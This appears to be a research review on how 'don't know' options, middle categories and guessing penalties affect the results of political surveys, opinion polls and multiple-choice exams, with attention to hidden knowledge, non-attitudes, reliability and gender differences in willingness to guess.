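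Robert Luskin and John Bullock reached much the same view in 2011 after two experiments on discouraging "don't know" answers in national surveys with live interviewers. On open-ended questions, where respondents must produce the answer themselves and luck rarely helps, discouragement improved the results only slightly. On closed-ended questions, they judged the improvement spurious. The blog post *Don't Know Means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011) quotes their conclusion: "Anyone searching for large caches of hidden knowledge, it appears, should look elsewhere." They advised against discouraging "don't know" and thought the only question left was whether to encourage it.

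The appendix *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* draws on both sets of experiments for a statistical model of quiz answers, and assumes that only about 3 percent of people who know a fact will mark "don't know". But the model also assumes that people either know a fact or do not, so it does not account for the hunches that Mondak had in mind.

Jessee (2015), in *“Don’t Know” Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, studied this question without pressing respondents to answer. Jessee's model treats correct, wrong and "don't know" responses as three separate outcomes and relates each to a person's general political knowledge. People who chose "don't know" knew less than those who answered wrongly, and this held across personality types. If "don't know" concealed partial knowledge, they should have known more. The result fits an old scoring scheme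 by the political scientist Philip Converse, who ranked wrong answers above "don't know". However, it concerns general political knowledge, and someone who is well informed overall can still be badly misled on one question.

These findings rule out a large reserve of hidden knowledge more convincingly than a small one. If 300 people who have said "don't know" each guess between two answers, the margin of error is nearly six points either way, so a true accuracy of 55 percent could easily look like chance. An edge of that size would be useful when pooling answers from a large group with independent errors. Chance-level accuracy can also hide differences between respondents. Some may do better than chance because they rule out an absurd option, while others do worse because they pick a familiar name that happens to be wrong. But a pooled result depends on average accuracy, and the critics of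 forcing have the stronger evidence about that average.

### Why a weight differs from a fact

In each of Peirce and Jastrow's trials, the subject felt a new sensation at his fingertip that depended, however faintly, on what the operator had just done. Someone who has never learned which party controls the legislature has no such signal. The correct option makes no stronger impression on them than the others, so d′ is zero and their forced guesses are right at the chance rate, however cautious or bold they are.

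The figures for the bold rater illustrate a second possible explanation. Survey respondents may have plenty of half-remembered facts but use them freely, because a wrong answer carries no penalty. They would then say "don't know" only when they had almost no evidence to go on, and their forced guesses would be close to chance. Exam candidates, by contrast, have studied the material and may lose marks for mistakes. Experiments of this kind can't settle whether people who say "don't know" to a question of opinion actually have one, because there is no correct answer to check a guess against.

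Comparing two chatbot answers involves both kinds of judgment. A rater who notices no difference in clarity may well still have a faint but useful impression of one, because both texts are on the screen. But checking a drug dose in one of the answers requires knowledge from outside the text, and a rater who never learned the dose can only guess, perhaps from how confident the answer sounds.

### Online respondents and looked-up answers

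People who have learned to fear mistakes may hide more knowledge than others do when they answer "don't know". In *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, Brown and Pope (2021) repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. They again found no sign of hidden knowledge on two of them, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study and Google Surveys. But respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, did conceal knowledge. Brown and Pope attribute this to the attention checks and other quality controls these workers are used to, which teach them to avoid errors. The same may be true of paid raters whose employers check their work. If so, their abstentions would hide more knowledge than those of ordinary survey respondents.

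In an online experiment, respondents who are pressed for an answer can search for it, which they can rarely do in a live interview. A correct "guess" may therefore come from a search rather than from what the person already knew. This could account for some of the difference on Mechanical Turk, if its workers are more willing to search than other respondents.

Researchers have disagreed about how often people look up answers to political questions. Clifford and Jerit (2016) report that several studies suggested few people do, but they give more weight to their own earlier experiment, which randomly assigned students to fill in a questionnaire online or in a laboratory. The online group scored significantly higher on political knowledge, and random assignment makes it unlikely that they simply knew more. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) describe searching as common even among respondents told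 not to do it. In a series of experiments and observational studies, they found that it consistently made knowledge scores less valid.

Asking people how sure they are might reduce the temptation to search for answers, because in theory someone who can admit to being unsure has less reason to do so. To test this idea, YouGov published an online experiment comparing ordinary multiple-choice questions with a format that also let respondents say how certain they were.

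Looking things up spoils a measurement of what people know, but an organizer may want people to do it when the aim is to find the right answer. A company that needs to know which of two medical answers is accurate has no reason to prefer a rater's unaided guess to a checked answer. However, raters who all consult the same web page will repeat its mistakes, so their agreement is little better evidence than one person's search.

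## Why people choose "don't know" in opinion surveys

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so researchers judge the quality of forced answers indirectly. They can ask the same people again later, or offer a "don't know" option to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether people say "don't know" more often because they have no opinion or because they want to save effort. Those who worry about recording answers from people with no opinion tend to recommend offering the option, while those who worry about missing opinions that people do hold recommend leaving it out.

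### Converse's evidence for non-attitudes

The best-known evidence for non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. He studied an American election survey that asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) explains why Converse did not think the others had changed their minds. The overall percentages hardly moved, so changes of mind in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers were also about as stable over four years as over two, although real changes of mind should accumulate.

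Converse proposed a model in which some people have a fixed opinion and always repeat it, while the rest have none and answer at random each time. Suppose 1,000 people answer a two-sided question and only 200 of them have an opinion. Two years later, about 400 of the other 800 switch sides and about 400 repeat their old answer by chance. About 600 people then look consistent, two thirds of them by chance. In a third round, the 400 who switched should split evenly, since they are all guessing, while about 400 of the 600 should repeat their answer again.

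The model fitted the answers almost perfectly on one question, which asked whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Converse estimated that fewer than one adult in five had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the answers to the other questions less closely, probably because a few people had changed their minds.

Critics such as Christopher Achen blamed unstable answers on the questions. If the wording is vague, someone with a steady but moderate view may agree one year and disagree the next. Converse replied that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers to the same questions. This shows the wording was clear enough for some people, though people who follow an issue closely may also find it easier to interpret a vague question the same way twice. After reviewing the dispute, Smith concluded that opinions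 probably lie on a continuum from nonexistent to settled, rather than falling into Converse's two distinct groups.

People also give opinions on things they can't know about. Smith cites a survey in the Cincinnati area in which 33 percent of respondents took sides on a law that did not exist. In a national survey, between 26 and 31 percent gave opinions on two real but extremely obscure bills. One of them, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have supported it because they inferred from its name that it would fight inflation. Because answers like these are not random, they can push a percentage to one side instead of towards 50.

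The older advice was therefore to make it easy for people to say they had no opinion. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share of such answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. But the questions Converse analyzed already let people decline to answer. In 1956, interviewers told respondents that "we don't expect everyone to have an opinion about all of these", and asked whether they had an opinion before asking what it was. Much of the instability therefore came from people who answered even though they could have declined.

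### Satisficing and the case for leaving the option out

A person who answers an opinion question properly has to understand it, recall what they know, weigh that knowledge and match their conclusion to one of the available answers. In 1991 Jon Krosnick argued that people often satisfice, meaning they cut this process short. They are more likely to do so when the question is hard, when they find such thinking difficult and when they have little motivation. A "don't know" option makes satisficing easy because it ends the task at once and nobody can call the answer wrong.

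Krosnick and colleagues tested this theory against the older advice in a 2002 paper, using nine experiments in three household surveys conducted face to face and by telephone around 1990. They compared people who could choose a no-opinion option with people who could not. People with little education and people who put little effort into answering chose the option more often. It was also more popular late in the survey, and when people answered secretly instead of aloud.

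Some of these patterns support satisficing better than others. The effect of education fits both accounts, because people with less education may satisfice more but may also have fewer opinions. The effect of answering in secret is ambiguous too. People may make less effort when no interviewer hears them, or they may feel freer to admit that they have no view. The effect of a question's position is harder to explain without satisficing, since people get tired during an interview but don't lose their opinions.

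To test the quality of the answers, the researchers also checked whether people answered consistently over time and whether their answers responded to a change in the question that ought to matter. For example, support for a public program should fall if its price rises. If leaving out the "don't know" option had let in many random answers, both consistency and responsiveness should have dropped. Neither did, and the researchers concluded that offering the option may lose meaningful opinions without improving the data.

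These tests detect random answers well only when many respondents are guessing. Suppose people with opinions repeat their answer 85 percent of the time and guessers 50 percent of the time. If 40 percent of respondents are guessing, overall consistency falls to 71 percent, which is easy to detect. If 5 percent are guessing, it falls only to about 83 percent, and a researcher would need thousands of people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

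The tests also cannot detect consistent answers that have no existing opinion behind them. Someone who always judges a bill by its name will give the same answer each time. Someone who has never thought about a program can still react sensibly to its price, which shows they understood the question but not that they had an opinion before the interview.

Poe and colleagues similarly found in 1988 that leaving out the "don't know" boxes for factual questions in a mail survey produced more usable answers with no clear loss of quality.

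Another argument against offering "don't know" is that some people choose it to avoid stating a socially unacceptable view. Elkjær and Wlezien cite Adam Berinsky's research on attitudes to racial integration as an example. If pollsters drop these respondents, the public looks more supportive of integration than it is.

### The 2024 online experiment

Elkjær and Wlezien tested whether the advice to omit a "don't know" option still holds for online surveys. In late 2022 they recruited 4,810 Americans from Prolific, an online panel, to match the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. They registered their hypotheses in advance. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and a random half could also choose "don't know". Both groups could skip questions.

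When people could skip questions but had no "don't know" option, they skipped 10 of 19,240, or 0.05 percent. When they also had a "don't know" option, they chose it or skipped 15 percent of the time. The rate of "don't know" answers was 38.5 percent on the estate tax, 20 percent on capital gains tax and between about 6 and 13 percent on the other six issues.

The option lowered average support for the policies from 67.3 to 58.8 percent of all respondents, and three of the eight questions no longer had a majority. But it had little effect on the balance between supporters and opponents. Among people who took a side, support moved an average of one percentage point further from an even split, a change that was not statistically significant.

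The effects were larger than average among people who knew little about politics. The researchers asked five factual questions at the end of the survey and classed the 18 percent of respondents who got at most one right as having low political information.

| Policy question | Shift away from 50–50, everyone who took a side | Shift away from 50–50, low-information respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | none | 10 points |
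| Abortion (*Roe v. Wade*) | 1.5–1.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Infrastructure bill | 1.5–1.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Transgender military service | under 1 point | 5.0 points |
| Minimum wage | 1.5–1.9 points | 3.0 points |
| COVID vaccine mandates | 3 points | none |
| Border security | under 1 point | none |
| Capital gains tax | none | none |

Among all respondents, only the shift on vaccine mandates was statistically significant, but in the low-information group, the shifts on the estate tax, abortion and infrastructure were significant. Highly informed respondents' answers hardly changed on the first five issues in the table. As a result, the gap between the best and worst informed changed by more than five points on four issues. Leaving out the "don't know" option made the gap look larger on transgender service and smaller on the estate tax. On infrastructure and abortion, it changed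 which group appeared more supportive.

Random guessing may not be the whole explanation. On the estate tax, 39 percent of low-information respondents who took a side wanted to keep the tax when "don't know" was available, compared with about 49 percent when it was not. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that roughly 56 percent of this group would choose "don't know". If all of them had guessed at random when the option was missing, support for keeping the tax would have risen only to about 45 percent. The remaining four points could easily be due to chance, but the people who abstained may also have leaned towards keeping the tax.

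People who were offered "don't know" but still gave an opinion were also more confident in their answers, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. The researchers see this as evidence that the option removes answers from people with no real opinion, since there is no clear reason to expect it under satisficing theory. But people with weak opinions are probably the most likely to choose "don't know" to save effort. If they do, the average confidence of the remaining answers rises even though these people had opinions to report.

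Elkjær and Wlezien also estimate how many of the forced answers were random. They assume that people who would have said "don't know" either choose a side with equal probability when forced or have a real opinion, and that these real opinions split the same way as those of people who answer when "don't know" is available. In a simplified version of the calculation, forcing everyone to answer lowers support by d × r × (t − 0.5), where d is the share who would say "don't know", r is the fraction of them who guess, and t is the support among people who take a side even when "don't know" is available. If d is 0.15, t is 0.68 and support drops by 0.01, r is about 0.37.

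Their own estimate is also 37 percent, with 73 percent among low-information respondents and 4 percent among the highly informed. These figures are rough. The one-point shift is uncertain enough that the overall fraction could be anywhere from zero to about 80 percent.

### How surveys display the option

Pew Research Center ran similar tests because some of its international surveys use interviewers and others are online. People skip questions less often online, so two countries could appear to differ in opinion only because not answering was easier in one of them. Pew asked Americans and Australians in online panels about foreign leaders and let a random half of each sample answer "Never heard of this person".

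Without a "don't know" option, 34 percent of Americans said they had some confidence in Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and 42 percent said they had not too much. With the option, these figures fell to 20 and 25 percent, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all hardly changed. Both moderate answers therefore fell by about 40 percent, and strong views made up a larger share of the remaining opinions.

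The same happened when Pew asked Australians to compare China's universities with those of other wealthy nations. The share who called them average fell from 47 to 33 percent when people could answer "not sure". Many of the "average" answers given without that option seem to have come from people who had no opinion.

Offering a "don't know" option rarely changed how countries compared. The main exception was American confidence in Olaf Scholz, then Germany's chancellor, which differed by 11 points between the versions with and without the option. That difference was still small compared with the range across the other countries, from 16 percent in Argentina to 76 percent in the Netherlands. Pew is inclined to offer the option in future online surveys, but these tests don't show how people would use it with an interviewer.

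Van de Maat's *Public opinion without opinions?* (2019) varied how visible the "don't know" option was. In February 2012, 5,728 members of a Dutch web panel each answered one of four randomly assigned versions of 14 opinion questions.

| Version | Average share unanswered | Unanswered on whether the UN has too little power | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" in the question and the answer list | 16% | 39% | 196 seconds |
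| "Don't know" in the answer list only | 14% | 35% | 186 seconds |
| No "don't know", but skipping allowed | 1% | 4% | 183 seconds |
| Answer required | 0% | 0% | 181 seconds |

Printing "don't know" in the answer list accounted for most of the difference, and mentioning it in the question added little. People did not finish sooner when the option was available, which suggests they did not use it mainly as a shortcut. Van de Maat concludes that they chose it after some thought. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the slowest version also had more text to read and the differences among the other three were not statistically significant. The average time could also hide a minority who rushed.

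The distribution of opinions barely changed once van de Maat dropped the blanks, and the majority changed only on questions where the public was almost evenly divided. Van de Maat takes this as a sign that the blanks were missing at random. But random guesses are hardest to detect when the public is evenly divided, because they leave the split unchanged. When people had to answer the question about the UN, 51 percent agreed that the UN had too little power. When "don't know" was an option, it was the most common response. A politician could read the forced result as a narrow mandate, although more than a third of the public may have had no view.

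### When the middle category hides a "don't know"

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, in *Middle alternatives revisited*, studied what people mean when they choose a middle answer, using a face-to-face survey of 3,113 people in Britain in 2008. Each respondent answered one question, on the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. All three questions had a "neither/nor" middle answer. Interviewers did not offer "don't know" but accepted it if people volunteered it.

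Between 12 and 30 percent of respondents chose the middle option, depending on the question. When interviewers asked them why, 75 to 90 percent of them had no opinion, and only 10 to 20 percent actually held a middle view. The researchers deliberately chose obscure topics, so the share with no opinion is probably lower on familiar ones.

Among people with no opinion, those with a degree were more likely to choose "neither agree nor disagree" instead of "don't know". Those interested in the subject were also more likely to do so, though this pattern was not statistically significant for nanotechnology. Sturgis and colleagues suggest that such people find it embarrassing to admit ignorance, and that the middle answer lets them save face without lying. People with little education may therefore choose "don't know" more often partly because educated people with no opinion choose the middle answer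 instead.

Offering "don't know" did little to reduce the share of people choosing the middle answer. In a follow-up survey, Sturgis and colleagues printed "don't know" on the answer card for a random half of respondents. On the question about the European Commission, this raised "don't know" answers from 24 to 31 percent, but the share choosing the middle answer hardly changed. On the question about genetically modified food, neither share changed much.

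Web surveys have produced different results. In the Dutch experiment, 30 percent of people who had to answer chose the midpoint of a scale on income differences, compared with about 20 percent of those who could see "don't know". Offering "don't know" also reduced midpoint answers among Wetzelhütter's Austrian students, especially those who hadn't voted in student elections and so probably knew less about the topic. People may find it easier to admit they have no opinion when there is no interviewer. The midpoint's label may also matter, since "neither/nor" literally describes someone without an opinion, while the Austrian scales had a face symbol or no label in the middle.

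In older experiments that Sturgis and colleagues review, leaving out the middle category made "don't know" answers more common, but the effect was usually small. Schuman and Presser found an average difference of only two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect was similarly small in the Austrian experiment.

However, some people who say "don't know" have mixed feelings. Smith describes a national survey on wind energy in which interviewers recorded the reason behind each "don't know" and classified 45 percent as ambivalence. A form with no place to record mixed feelings may count these people as having no opinion.

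Others pick a side if there is no middle option, and they don't necessarily split evenly. When Wetzelhütter asked students about support from the student union, 24 percent said they were somewhat dissatisfied on a four-point scale. On a five-point scale, only 13 percent gave that answer, not counting those who chose the midpoint. Without a midpoint, many students with moderate views had apparently chosen the mildly negative answer.

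### Individual answers and the population estimate

A "don't know" option can remove worthless answers and still make a population estimate worse. Elkjær and Wlezien's estimates show roughly what a survey gains and loses for every 100 people asked.

| Group | Would choose "don't know" | Would guess if forced | Would give a real opinion if forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15 | 5–6 | 9–10 |
| Low political information | 22–23 | 16 | 6 |
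| High political information | 11 | under 1 | 10 |

Offering a "don't know" option mostly removes guesses from people who know little about politics, but it mostly loses real opinions from highly informed people. Researchers who want each recorded answer to reflect a real opinion therefore have good reason to offer the option to the less informed group.

Offering a "don't know" option matters little if a survey only compares support with opposition among the public as a whole, since the average shift was one point. The option reduces the number of usable answers by 15 percent on average, which widens the margin of error by about 8 percent. The margin widens by about 28 percent on the estate tax, but forced answers from the least informed are also most misleading on that issue. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that it is usually better to omit the option on prominent issues and that there is a stronger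 case for offering it on obscure ones.

Estimating how much of the whole public supports a policy is harder, because neither version of the question gives the right figure. If 68 percent of people with an opinion support a policy and 5 or 6 percent of the public has no opinion, true support is about 64 or 65 percent of the public. Forcing an answer would raise the figure to about 67 percent, because half of the people without an opinion would guess in favor. Offering "don't know" would lower the figure to about 58 percent, because some supporters would choose that option as a shortcut, so forcing an answer comes closer in this case.

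Among people with low political information, the order can reverse. If 16 in 100 have no opinion and 65 percent of the rest support the policy, true support is about 55 percent. A forced question would show about 63 percent, and a question with a "don't know" option would show about 50 percent.

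## How exam scoring changes the decision to leave a blank

Unlike opinion polls, exams score both answers and blanks, so examiners can change how many questions students leave blank by changing the number of marks a blank receives.

Suppose a right answer earns one mark, a blank earns b and a wrong answer loses c. A student whose chance of being right is p can expect p − c(1 − p) marks from answering. This is more than a blank earns when p is greater than (b + c)/(1 + c).

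Number-right scoring counts only correct answers, so b and c are both zero. The threshold is also zero, so a student who wants the highest score should answer every question, even those they haven't had time to read.

Formula scoring deducts marks for wrong answers but not for blanks. The score is S = R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options per question. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 1/k, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. On a four-option question, a blind guess gains one mark a quarter of the time and loses a third of a mark three quarters of the time, so on average it gains nothing.

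Frary's 1988 teaching guide, *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of a student with 25 right and 12 wrong answers on a test with five options per question. The formula deducts three marks, leaving 22. This deduction is correct if the student guessed blindly on 15 questions and got three of them right.

Students who know a little are in a different position.

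| Options ruled out, of four | Chance that a guess is right | Average gain from guessing, number-right scoring | Average gain from guessing, formula scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1/4 mark | 0 |
| One | 33% | 1/3 mark | 1/9 mark |
| Two | 50% | 1/2 mark | 1/3 mark |

With one option ruled out, a guess earns a mark one time in three and loses a third of a mark two times in three, for an average gain of 1/9 of a mark (1/3 − 2/9). A cautious student who leaves 15 such questions blank therefore scores 1⅔ marks less on average than an equally knowledgeable student who guesses.

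For years, examiners who used formula scoring told students not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that students who ignored this instruction would tend to outscore equally able students who obeyed it. Most later instructions encourage guessing whenever a student can rule out an option. But Frary notes that some students still omit such questions, often because they mistakenly believe that even blind guessing will lower their score. The blog post *Shut Up And Guess* describes a student who admitted that guessing would raise his score but refused because he thought tests should measure knowledge, not luck.

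Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, point out that under formula scoring, a student who cares only about the expected score never does worse by answering than by omitting. Such students therefore have no reason to leave anything blank, and examiners must rely on them to follow the instructions. A heavier penalty would give them a reason. If a wrong answer lost a student a full mark, answering would raise the expected score only when the student had more than a 50 percent chance of being right, however many options there were. But students who had ruled out one option of four would then do better to leave the question blank, and their score on it would not reflect what they knew.

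### Lord's premise

The original case for formula scoring assumed that students either know an answer or guess at random among all the options. The psychometrician Frederic Lord called this "usually totally implausible". His *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974) proposed a weaker assumption, that students may have any amount of partial knowledge but omit questions under formula scoring only when they would otherwise have guessed blindly. If so, formula scores measure ability better than number-right scores. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* (1988) adds that formula scores are also more reliable whenever students omit any questions.

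For example, a student might know 20 answers on a test of 40 four-option questions and have no idea about the rest. Under number-right scoring, the student guesses the other 20 and gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Another student with the same knowledge could easily finish three marks ahead. Under formula scoring, both would leave 20 blanks and score 20.

The deduction reduces the effect of luck on scores only by leading students to leave questions blank instead of guessing. If everyone answers every question, formula scores are number-right scores on a different scale, and they rank the students in the same order.

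Lord called for experiments to test the premise, and researchers compared students' guesses on omitted questions with chance, much as Sturgis and colleagues later did for political knowledge. Frary summarizes the results. In 1977, Cross and Frary found that students beat chance on these questions and that the marks they gained were related to their personality. Rowley and Traub found a similar result that year among students who believed they knew nothing about a question. But in 1984, Angoff and Schrader compared large, equivalent groups of students and saw no reason to think the missing answers would have been right more often than chance. Two years later, Albanese reanalyzed their data and found above-chance success in one phase of the study.

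On this evidence, the premise could be roughly true on average, but an exam gives each student a separate mark. Rowley and Traub argued that even if only a few students misjudged their own ignorance, those students would suffer unfairly, and their scores would partly measure something other than knowledge. Caution can also raise a student's score. A student who has mistakenly ruled out the correct answer will always lose marks by guessing among the others, so a more timid student with the same false belief scores higher by leaving the question blank.

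### Evidence from medical exams

Many of the more recent experiments come from medical schools that use "progress tests". Students in every year take the same test, set at the level of a graduating doctor, so beginners cannot answer most of it. Schools in several countries have therefore used formula scoring with a "don't know" option, often printed as a question mark.

Muijtjens, Mameren and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, let students choose "don't know" and then made them answer the same items. Formula scoring was more reliable than number-right scoring, but it gave lower scores to students who seldom guessed. Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) report in *The don't know option in progress testing* that later writers cited these results both for and against formula scoring in progress tests.

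Ravesloot and colleagues ran an experiment with 337 Dutch radiology residents at different stages of a five-year training program. They split a regular test of 200 true/false questions into two halves, A and B. A random half of the residents took A with formula scoring, in which each wrong answer to a true/false question cancels a right one, and then B with number-right scoring. The others took B with formula scoring and then A with number-right scoring.

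The published averages allow a rough check of Lord's premise.

| | Half A | Half B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula scoring: right | 53% | 52% |
| Formula scoring: wrong | 21% | 18% |
| Formula scoring: "don't know" | 26% | 30% |
| Number-right scoring: right | 65% | 68% |
| Implied accuracy of the additional answers | 49% | 51% |

On half A, for example, removing the "don't know" option produced answers to another 26 percent of the questions but raised the share of right answers by only 13 points, the gain expected from tossing a coin. The comparison is imperfect because everyone took the number-right half second, when they may have been tired, and the margin of error is several points. Still, it gives no sign that the residents as a group were holding back much knowledge.

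Ravesloot and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the "don't know" option distorted scores considerably. They used each resident's number-right score as a measure of knowledge and examined what else predicted the formula score. After allowing for length of training, knowledge explained 27 percent of the variation in formula scores and use of "don't know" explained another 8 percent. Among residents of the same sex with the same number-right score, each additional percentage point of "don't know" answers went with a formula score 0.39 points lower for men and 0.25 points lower for women. Residents who knew more lost more by abstaining, perhaps because they had more partial knowledge that could have helped them guess correctly.

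These figures probably overstate the effect of caution. A loss of 0.39 points per omitted question implies that the residents would have been right on about 70 percent of those questions, far above the accuracy in the table. The number-right score is also a noisy measure of knowledge. Someone who knew more than that score showed would tend to do better on the formula-scored half and to leave fewer blanks there, even if caution had no effect.

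Formula scoring did better on reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the questions rank the people taking the test. Reliability averaged 0.74 with formula scoring and 0.62 with number-right scoring, and formula scoring was ahead in nine of ten comparisons within a training year. *The don't know option in progress testing* reports that, in those nine comparisons, a 100-question number-right test would have needed between 33 and 230 more questions to be as reliable.

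But a score can become more reliable without becoming a better measure of knowledge. Students who are cautious on one question tend to be cautious on others, so caution makes scores more consistent, just as knowledge does. Some of the gain in reliability may therefore come from measuring willingness to guess.

Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, found the opposite for reliability. They gave 298 Dutch medical students half of a 200-question test under each method. Reliability on the two halves was 0.80 and 0.82 with number-right scoring, but 0.73 and 0.77 with formula scoring. The researchers had left out first-year students and the hardest questions, so formula scoring probably had less blind guessing to prevent.

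Their statistical model may also have contributed. It ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and the researchers discarded questions that didn't fit the model, 36 under formula scoring and 12 under number-right scoring. The most common fault was that students who answered wrongly had higher average ability than those who answered correctly or chose "I don't know". Yet Jessee's work on political quizzes suggests that people who answer wrongly often know more than people who decline to answer, so some of the discarded questions may have been sound.

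The strongest evidence that cautious students lose marks comes from Dutch medical schools. In 2022, they replaced their progress test, which let students choose a question mark instead of answering, with a computerized test that has no such option and chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers. Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, followed 5,914 students who took both tests. Among first-years with the same score on the old test, those who had used the question mark one standard deviation more often scored about 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new one. This difference shrank steadily to 0.22 among fifth-years.

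The noise that weakens Ravesloot and colleagues' estimate would make this finding less likely, because weaker students usually leave more blanks and so should do worse on the new test. However, the new test also differed in other ways; for instance, students could no longer move freely between questions. When van Wijk and colleagues grouped the fifth-years by similar score patterns, heavy users of the question mark mostly did worse on the new test than others in their group. This reversal is hard to interpret because the researchers used scores on the new test to form the groups.

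### Risk attitude and gender

A student's willingness to guess affects their score whenever a blank and a wrong answer earn different marks. Researchers have mainly studied whether this puts women at a disadvantage, because women take fewer risks on average.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, worked with the organizers of a mathematics contest for pupils in the Madrid region. On all 25 questions, a right answer earned five points and a wrong one earned nothing. A blank earned nothing on the first 13 questions and one point on the last 12. A blind guess among the five options also earns one point on average, so the last 12 questions gave the same incentives as formula scoring.

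Across 9,906 tests, girls left 0.17 standard deviations more blanks than boys on the first 13 questions, where a blank could never help. Rewarding blanks added another 0.14 to the gap. The reward also widened the gender gap in scores from 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations and moved girls down about ten more places in a ranking of roughly a thousand. Its effect was concentrated among the strongest participants and was not significant among the weakest.

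In a questionnaire after the contest, girls reported less confidence and more aversion to risk than boys, and Iriberri and Rey-Biel concluded that risk aversion explained most of the difference in blanks. But they measured risk aversion by asking participants how sure they had needed to be before answering when a blank was worth a point. That is close to asking how many questions they had left blank, so the answers would account for the difference whatever its cause.

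Results from Turkey are also hard to explain by a general dislike of risk. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* analyzes the country's college admissions test and finds that women skipped significantly more questions than men only in the quantitative track. Within that track, the gap was larger in mathematics, and men skipped more in literature. Confidence in a particular subject would explain this pattern more easily.

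Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied Chile's national college entrance exam before and after examiners abolished the penalty for wrong answers. A large gender gap in skipped questions shrank after the change. Gender gaps in scores also shrank, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited* (Diez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues, 2026) examined a milder reform to a professional exam, which had mixed effects. The reform removed one answer option from each question, raising the average score from a blind guess to zero. Candidates each answered nine more questions after the change, according to WIA Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions*. Women in the top half of scorers were more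 likely than men to skip questions, but in the bottom fifth men skipped more. The reform reduced the gender difference in skipping among candidates who answered most of the questions.

Leaving more blanks does not always mean losing marks. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried a penalty in a microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 Spanish undergraduates. Women outscored men on both kinds of question, and by more on those with penalties. The penalty benefited able students most, and more of those students were women. However, Riukula (2023), in *Gender differences in multiple-choice questions and the risk of losing points*, reports that women in a Finnish microeconomics course left more penalized questions blank than men with similar earlier results, and lost points by doing so.

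Among the radiology residents, women chose "don't know" about three percentage points more often than men with similar knowledge and training. This did not lower their overall scores, apparently because they were better at choosing which questions to leave. The evidence that women omit more questions is therefore fairly consistent, but the effect on their scores ranges from none to a modest loss, mainly among the most able. Cautious men lose marks in the same way, but comparing group averages does not show this.

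### Marks for blanks, confidence and partial knowledge

Examiners can give credit for a blank instead of deducting marks for an error, as the Madrid contest did. Under this scheme, called Traub's rule, a blank earns 1/k of a mark and a wrong answer loses nothing. The student with 20 right answers and 20 blanks on a four-option test would score 25 instead of 20, but the ranking of students and the threshold for answering are the same as under formula scoring. Even so, *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) cites some evidence that Traub's rule produces more reliable and valid scores, and that students prefer it. Iriberri and Rey-Biel cite research showing that people who dislike risk omit fewer questions when examiners reward blanks than when they penalize errors. The Madrid results show that the difference between the sexes can persist when blanks are rewarded.

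In confidence-based marking, also called certainty-based marking, students answer each question and report how sure they are. In a version with three confidence levels, a right answer earns one, two or three marks, and a wrong answer loses zero, two or six. Students get the most marks on average by choosing the lowest level when their chance of being right is below 67 percent, the middle level between 67 and 80 percent, and the highest above that. Because a wrong answer at the lowest level loses no marks, students have no reason to leave a blank, even when they have only a hunch. In forecasting tournaments, participants instead give an exact probability, which organizers grade with the Brier score.

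Certainty-based marking can also distinguish a student who doesn't know from one who is confidently wrong, which formula scoring does not explicitly do. According to van Wijk and colleagues, earlier studies linked certainty-based marking to higher reliability and found that students generally consider it fair. But students' attitudes to risk still affect their scores. Cautious students tend to understate their confidence in answers that are probably right, so they earn fewer marks than they could.

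Another approach, elimination testing, gives students credit for marking the options they believe are wrong, so someone who can rule out one of four no longer has to choose between guessing and leaving a blank. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports fewer blanks than under formula scoring. In an exam where men and women had left different numbers of blanks, elimination testing significantly reduced the difference. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* finds no disadvantage for women when a test that penalizes wrong answers also rewards partial knowledge.

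### Guessing noise against willingness to guess

All these designs have to balance two sources of error, luck in students' guesses and differences in how readily students guess. The balance depends on the length of the test. Suppose a student has ruled out one option on each of 20 four-option questions. Under formula scoring, a student who leaves them all blank loses 2.2 marks on average. Answering them all avoids that loss but adds luck with a standard deviation of 2.8 marks, so the blanks distort the score less than the guesses would. The average loss from blanks grows in proportion to the number of such questions, while the standard deviation from guessing grows only with its square root. The two are equal at 32 such questions, and above that number blanks distort the score more.

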